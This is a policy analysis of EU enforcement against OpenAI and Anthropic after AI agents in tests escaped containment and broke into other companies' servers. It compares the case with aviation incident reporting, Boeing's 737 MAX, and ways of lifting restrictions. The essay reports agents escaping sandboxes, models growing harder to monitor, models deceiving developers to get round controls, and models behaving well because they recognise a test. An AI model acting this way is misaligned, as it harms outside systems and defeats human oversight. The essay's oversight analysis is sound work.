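Virkkunen did not name any recipients in August. In October she confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient.

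The Commission later asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and security in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This matters beyond the summer's breaches because the answer could affect how far the Commission can trust any developer's safeguards.

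On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Both accounts can be true, because officials can prepare a case while they read the replies. They could still decide not to open proceedings.

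Reports differ on when the questioning began. Mätzler and Euractiv date the first requests to August, while Stanciuc says the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The most likely explanation is that the Commission sent at least two rounds, with general questions about security in August and questions about the breaches in the autumn. The Commission has not published a list of the August recipients. Virkkunen said at the time that it had left out some developers it was already in close contact with, so OpenAI or Anthropic might have received its first formal request later.

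News outlets also used the word "investigation" for different things. In October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating the two companies, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* announced in its headline that an investigation had begun. Both were fair in everyday language, since the Commission was trying to find out whether the companies had broken the law. But the procedural rules distinguish between investigating a company and opening the formal proceedings that can lead to a fine. As of 6 December the Commission had announced no such proceedings. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) wrote that the companies faced a formal investigation, but this was still only planned.

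### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The AI Act exempts research, and the breaches happened during tests, so legal experts questioned in October whether the act covers the breaches. People who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting round this by treating the breaches as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

There are good reasons to exempt research. Without an exemption, a university or a small company might have to satisfy a regulator before trying out an idea, and the AI Office would have to supervise thousands of harmless experiments. Companies also need to know in advance which activities the law covers. If the Commission stretched the act to cover the most alarming case, developers could reasonably worry that it would do the same in other cases.

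The usual argument for the exemption depends on experiments staying inside the laboratory, but OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another company that had not agreed to take part in a test. A company that also sells models in Europe has to assess their risks, and a failure to contain a similar model in testing may be evidence that it assessed those risks badly.

The exemption may protect OpenAI more than Anthropic, because it is meant for work on models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI was testing research models. One of the three Anthropic models was an unreleased research model, but the other two were older. If either of those was already on sale when it broke into a real system, Anthropic would find it harder to claim that it was only doing research.

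The Commission can ask how a company protects the models it already sells without settling this, and a misleading answer is a separate ground for a fine. A fine for the breaches themselves would be riskier, since the company could ask the Court of Justice to cancel it. If the court decided that the exemption covers escapes during testing, legislators would have to amend the act, because tougher enforcement could not fix the problem.

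### How far to go now

In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for much firmer action in an open letter to the leaders of EU countries. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies declare about themselves, because the most demanding duties rest on those declarations.

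The Commission has taken a more gradual approach. It has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected these to intensify after August 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, which summarizes the Commission's published answers to common questions. These discussions can quickly correct misunderstandings and help a new regulator learn how the companies work. A hurried first case could fail in court, and losing over the research exemption might make other developers less afraid of the AI Office.

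As the letter argues, the Commission can do more without waiting for the companies' replies to resolve everything. It can already evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, which would produce evidence that doesn't rely on the companies' own accounts. The case for removing a model from the market is much weaker, because the breaches came from tests with reduced safeguards. The letter also states that AI systems attacked European IT systems, but the Commission was still asking the companies where the EU had been affected.

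To fine OpenAI, the Commission would have to establish that a duty applied during the tests and that the company broke it intentionally or negligently. The warnings OpenAI missed might help prove negligence, but they would not overcome the research exemption. The Commission could reasonably open formal proceedings to test both points, since doing so would not commit it to a fine.

### Staff, expertise and political pressure

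In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which is useful for a case about hacking. The EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support.

Forty people is a reasonable start but a small staff for the work, with only three or four for each of the twelve developers that have published a safety policy. METR needed eleven weeks to assess one question at Anthropic. If a thorough evaluation took ten people three months, the whole unit could complete 16 a year, with nobody left to read incident reports or prepare court cases. The AI Office as a whole also enforces other parts of the act, including some of the rules on banned practices and on telling people when they are dealing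 with AI.

The scientific panel adds expertise that the office would struggle to hire. Its members include Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, and the Commission can appoint members directly to carry out evaluations. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and self-improving AI (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). But the Commission appointed the panel only in June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), and most members have academic jobs. They can advise on what to look for but cannot replace permanent staff who follow one company for years.

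In August the office also launched a secure tool for people working with AI developers to report possible breaches, and a separate channel for businesses that build products on these models. Both could reveal problems that companies leave out of their own declarations, though it is too early to tell how many people will use them.

Political pressure may constrain the Commission more than staffing does. It conducts diplomacy with the United States, and the two companies nearest to formal proceedings are American. The Commission has been seeking a global agreement on AI and had failed to win over President Trump. It renewed the effort after the November midterms, hoping that his weaker position would help, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A large fine on an American company could complicate those talks. But doing nothing would weaken the Commission's case, because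 it would be asking other governments to accept rules that it did not enforce itself.

Nobody has shown that diplomacy has slowed this case. Just over three months passed between the first requests and the reports of formal proceedings, which is not long for a new regulator dealing with disputed law. The Commission also sent requests to Chinese companies, which makes it harder to accuse it of singling out American ones.

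The greater concern is that outsiders could not tell if politics did interfere. In the United States, a state attorney general can sue when federal agencies hold back, as California did. In the EU, no other authority can enforce these duties if the Commission does not. Once the Commission opens proceedings, it has to adopt a decision to close them. But if it never opens them, it does not have to adopt a decision or explain itself, and the public could not tell whether the companies had given good answers or the Commission had been afraid to act.

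## Punishing breaches without losing incident reports, and stepping back down

Most of what officials know about the summer's breaches came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic found its own breaches only because it chose to search old test records. If a regulator punishes companies for what they report, the next company may search less carefully or keep quiet. But if the regulator forgives everything companies report, they can be careless and avoid punishment by reporting the breach afterward. American aviation regulators have been dealing with this problem for fifty years.

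### How pilots can report their own mistakes

Investigators of a 1974 airline crash found that people in aviation were not sharing safety information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. In April 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting scheme. It handed the scheme to the space agency NASA that August because it expected people to report more freely if the regulator never learned their names.

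The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes a scheme in which anyone, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, can send NASA a report form with their name on a detachable strip. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy. It also removes other identifying details, sends urgent warnings to the FAA and publishes regular summaries. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports, and its regulations prohibit it from using them to punish anyone.

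The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way. In that case it can record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they reported it within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

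NASA's scheme protects pilots who report honest mistakes, which gives them a selfish reason to report, and AOPA notes that they often file for this protection. But NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

An AI regulator could not copy all of this. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but there are only a dozen or so leading AI developers, so the technical details of an incident would often identify the company. The aviation scheme also mainly protects individuals who could lose their livelihoods, whereas most AI reporting duties fall on companies. The closest equivalent would be to protect engineers who promptly report their own mistakes.

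### The FAA's move from penalties to correction

In June 2015 the FAA extended this tolerance to its ordinary enforcement. FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Philosophy* (2015) told staff to find and correct the causes of simple mistakes and flawed procedures, for example through training. Intentional or reckless violations still called for strong enforcement, and companies that repeated or failed to correct a violation could also face penalties. An FAA leaflet (2022) says that enforcement will not be "the first tool in the toolbox".

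Two years later a senior official, Ali Bahrami, called the policy an "overwhelming success". The Flight Safety Foundation reported that enforcement actions had fallen by 70 per cent and that the FAA had corrected more than 8,000 safety problems without taking enforcement action. The fall in enforcement shows that inspectors followed the policy, but it doesn't show that flying became safer.

GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020) found that the FAA could not tell whether the policy had improved safety. No office was in charge of it, and only three of the eight offices using it had begun to evaluate its effects. The decline was also mostly in milder measures such as warning letters. These fell from 6,000 a year in 2012 to 2,000, while legal actions declined only slightly, according to AIN's *GAO Seeks Better Oversight of FAA's Compliance Approach* (2020).

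### What Boeing did not tell the FAA about the 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019 two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames both Boeing and the FAA.

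In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees called authorised representatives. Four of them knew about the simulator test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, which were central to both crashes. Boeing did not deal with them properly, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. In a company survey that year, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

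The FAA also failed to share information internally. Some of its flight-test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but the office that let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not know this.

The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same fault. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit realised what was wrong and told the crew which switches to turn off. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know how to solve the problem. Reports of near misses may therefore need follow-up questions, even when the person reporting is honest.

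The 2015 policy did not cause all of this. Boeing's simulator test and its plan to play down MCAS came before the policy, and GAO's review did not cover the delegation scheme. But persuasion achieved little once Boeing resisted. In November 2018 the FAA began a compliance action against Boeing for putting undue pressure on its representatives. Boeing asked for three extensions before it replied, the FAA rejected the reply, and the matter was still open in mid-2020.

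In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it might fail. The law also gave the FAA power to approve or reject individual representatives, prohibited companies from interfering with their work, and extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for conspiring to defraud the FAA. The FAA nevertheless kept both delegation and its cooperative policy.

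### AI incident reports and near misses

California, New York and the European Union set different deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine compares when the two states' deadlines start, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* confirms that New York's final law kept its 72-hour limit.

| | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
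|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer learns that its model was involved |

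When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how long it is. If a New York developer takes three weeks to decide whether an event qualifies, it can report on day 24 and still be on time. California's clock starts when the incident is discovered, but it may be unclear whose discovery counts. At OpenAI, one team noticed the agents' message board weeks before the managers who later led the response knew about it. It would be better to start the clock when anyone responsible for safety or security has good reason to suspect an incident. The first report could be brief, since California requires little more than a short description and lets developers amend it later.

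The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers few near misses. Three of its four types of incident require actual harm. If thieves steal a model's weights, for example, the developer has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth type occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This can include events during internal use, but sensibly excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. But an agent that escapes through a software flaw without deceiving its developer is not covered, even if it could easily have caused serious harm.

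The European code goes further on hacking, requiring developers to report a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights within five days. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face one day after realising that its agents were responsible, so it would have met that deadline. The code does not generally require developers to report near misses, such as the warnings in May and June, and the AI Act's research exemption may cover the tests anyway.

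SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, and so does New York's law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But nothing in SB 53 stops the attorney general from suing a company over what it reports. California will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. An annual summary would be too late to help a rival whose test network has the same flaw. NASA, by contrast, hides who made a report and publishes what happened. California could send other developers an urgent technical warning that leaves out the reporting company's name, as NASA does for airlines.

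### What to protect and what to punish

Suppose a company discovers a breach that nobody else knows about. If it reports the breach, it pays a penalty a. If it hides the breach, the regulator finds out with probability q, and the company then pays a larger penalty b. Reporting is cheaper if

a < q × b.

If a is $10 million, b must be above $200 million when the regulator has a 5 per cent chance of finding out, but only above $25 million when the chance is 40 per cent.

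California's penalties are too low to pass this test. A developer that breaks its own safety framework and causes a reportable incident risks a penalty of up to $1 million for the breach if it reports the incident. If it hides the incident and the state finds out, it risks up to another $1 million for failing to report. Assuming the maximum penalty each time, hiding the incident is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 50 per cent. This calculation leaves out lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, which could cost far more than the penalties and could favour either choice.

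A regulator could improve these incentives by publishing in advance how it will treat different kinds of conduct.

| What the company did | Response |
|---|---|
| Made an honest mistake, reported it promptly and corrected it | No penalty, but the regulator checks the correction |
| Acted recklessly but reported promptly and fully | A reduced penalty for the recklessness |
| Knew of a fault and failed to fix it | A full penalty, even if nobody was harmed |
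| Hid an incident or made a false statement | A separate and heavier penalty on top of any other |

The second row is the hardest to get right. For example, a developer's security team might warn in writing that a test network has an open connection to the internet. Managers run the test anyway to meet a launch date, and AI agents break into a hospital's records. The company reports everything the next day. Under the aviation reporting scheme, a pilot who knowingly took a comparable risk would still face a penalty, and the FAA's 2015 order calls for strong enforcement against recklessness. If reporting spared the AI company all punishment, its managers would know before the test that they could take the risk and report it afterwards.

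But the company still needs a reason to report. Suppose the normal penalty for the recklessness is $300 million, reduced to $200 million for a prompt and full report. If the regulator has a 40 per cent chance of discovering an unreported breach, reporting is cheaper on average only if a company caught hiding one would pay more than $500 million in total. Without the reduction, that total would have to exceed $750 million.

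The regulator could also promise not to use the report itself as evidence of guilt, but still use the logs and emails it could have demanded anyway. The security staff who gave the warning and the employees who prepared the report should have full protection whatever happens to the company.

A company will tend to describe its recklessness as an honest mistake. Written warnings and records of earlier near misses help a regulator tell the difference. Using this evidence may lead managers to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing, so the regulator should treat missing safety records as a fault in themselves.

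### Whistleblowers and outside auditors

A regulator can also discourage companies from hiding breaches by finding other sources of information. A whistleblower told the committee investigating Boeing about the survey on undue pressure. Another employee, Ed Pierson, had warned a senior manager in June 2018 that pressure to produce the 737 MAX quickly was affecting safety. They met five weeks later, but Boeing continued to speed up production. Pierson's warning was about the factory rather than MCAS, so acting on it might not have prevented the crashes, but his experience shows why employees need to be able to report concerns outside the company.

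SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

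These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who sees an agent escape has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to MultiState. Legislators could easily close both gaps by protecting anyone who works for a developer, including contractors.

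Whistleblowers know where to look, but they may be mistaken or see only part of a problem, and their reports don't come on a schedule. Outside auditors can check records regularly, but they have a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them. Boeing's authorised representatives had a similar conflict because they were supposed to act for the FAA while working for Boeing.

An experiment in Gujarat tested a way to reduce this conflict. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that auditors chosen and paid by industrial plants often recorded pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. An AI regulator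 could use the same system. However, checking a developer's safeguards requires more judgement than measuring pollution, so a second auditor could more easily disagree in good faith.

### When to lift a restriction

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash and let it fly again 20 months later, in November 2020. Before flying it again, airlines had to install software that compares two sensors and stops MCAS from activating repeatedly. They also had to change some wiring, test-fly each aircraft and train pilots in a simulator.

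These conditions addressed the causes of the crashes, but they did not test how well Boeing built its aircraft. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. Boeing's settlement with prosecutors required three years of good behaviour, and that period was due to end two days later. Prosecutors later concluded that Boeing had broken the settlement's terms. If the accident had happened a few months later, the settlement might have ended without anyone noticing that the company had failed to reform.

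After the accident, the FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after inspecting the production lines. In 2019, it had also stopped Boeing from certifying finished 737 MAX aircraft as safe to fly, and it gave back part of this power in September 2025. The FAA and Boeing then certified aircraft in alternate weeks, so the agency could keep checking Boeing's work directly. In both cases, the FAA relaxed its control in steps it could reverse.

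Emergency orders should expire unless officials justify extending them. A restriction based on a proven fault should last until the company shows that it has corrected the fault, with a review at least every few months. The company must be able to get the restriction lifted once it does so, or it has less reason to spend money on the correction.

A short period without incidents is weak evidence that a company has fixed the problem. A company with Anthropic's rate of one breach in about 23,500 test runs would complete 5,000 runs without a breach about four times out of five, even if it had fixed nothing. A regulator would need to see about 70,000 runs without a breach to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen.

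Suppose a regulator has barred a developer from letting a model act as an agent on the open internet, after agents escaped from a test and entered another company's servers. The regulator could set these conditions for lifting the restriction.

| What the developer must show | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It has found and removed the cause | Independent experts spend four weeks trying to get agents out of the test environment, and fail |
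| Its monitoring works | Testers stage 50 escapes without telling the monitoring staff, who stop all 50 |
| Escapes are rarer than before | 70,000 runs under conditions like the original ones, inside a sealed copy of the internet, without an escape |
| Its reports are reliable | An auditor compares a random sample of logs with the company's incident reports and finds no serious omission |

Stopping all 50 staged escapes would give 95 per cent confidence that staff catch at least 94 per cent of similar ones. If they missed one, the figure would fall to about 91 per cent, and the regulator would have to judge whether that was good enough. The conditions overlap on purpose, because a model that recognises a test may behave well in all 70,000 runs.

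The regulator would have 30 days from receiving the evidence to decide, and would have to publish its reasons if it refused. If it agreed, agents could use only approved websites for the first two months. For the next two, they could use the whole internet, but only for a tenth of customers. The restriction would then end, but the auditor would keep sampling logs for another year, since this would cost the company far less than the restriction did.

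A new escape during this period would return the developer to the previous stage for 14 days while the regulator investigated. That would give the developer a reason to hide an escape, so the penalty for hiding one has to be much worse. If the auditor found an unreported escape in the logs, the developer would have to meet all the conditions again from the beginning.
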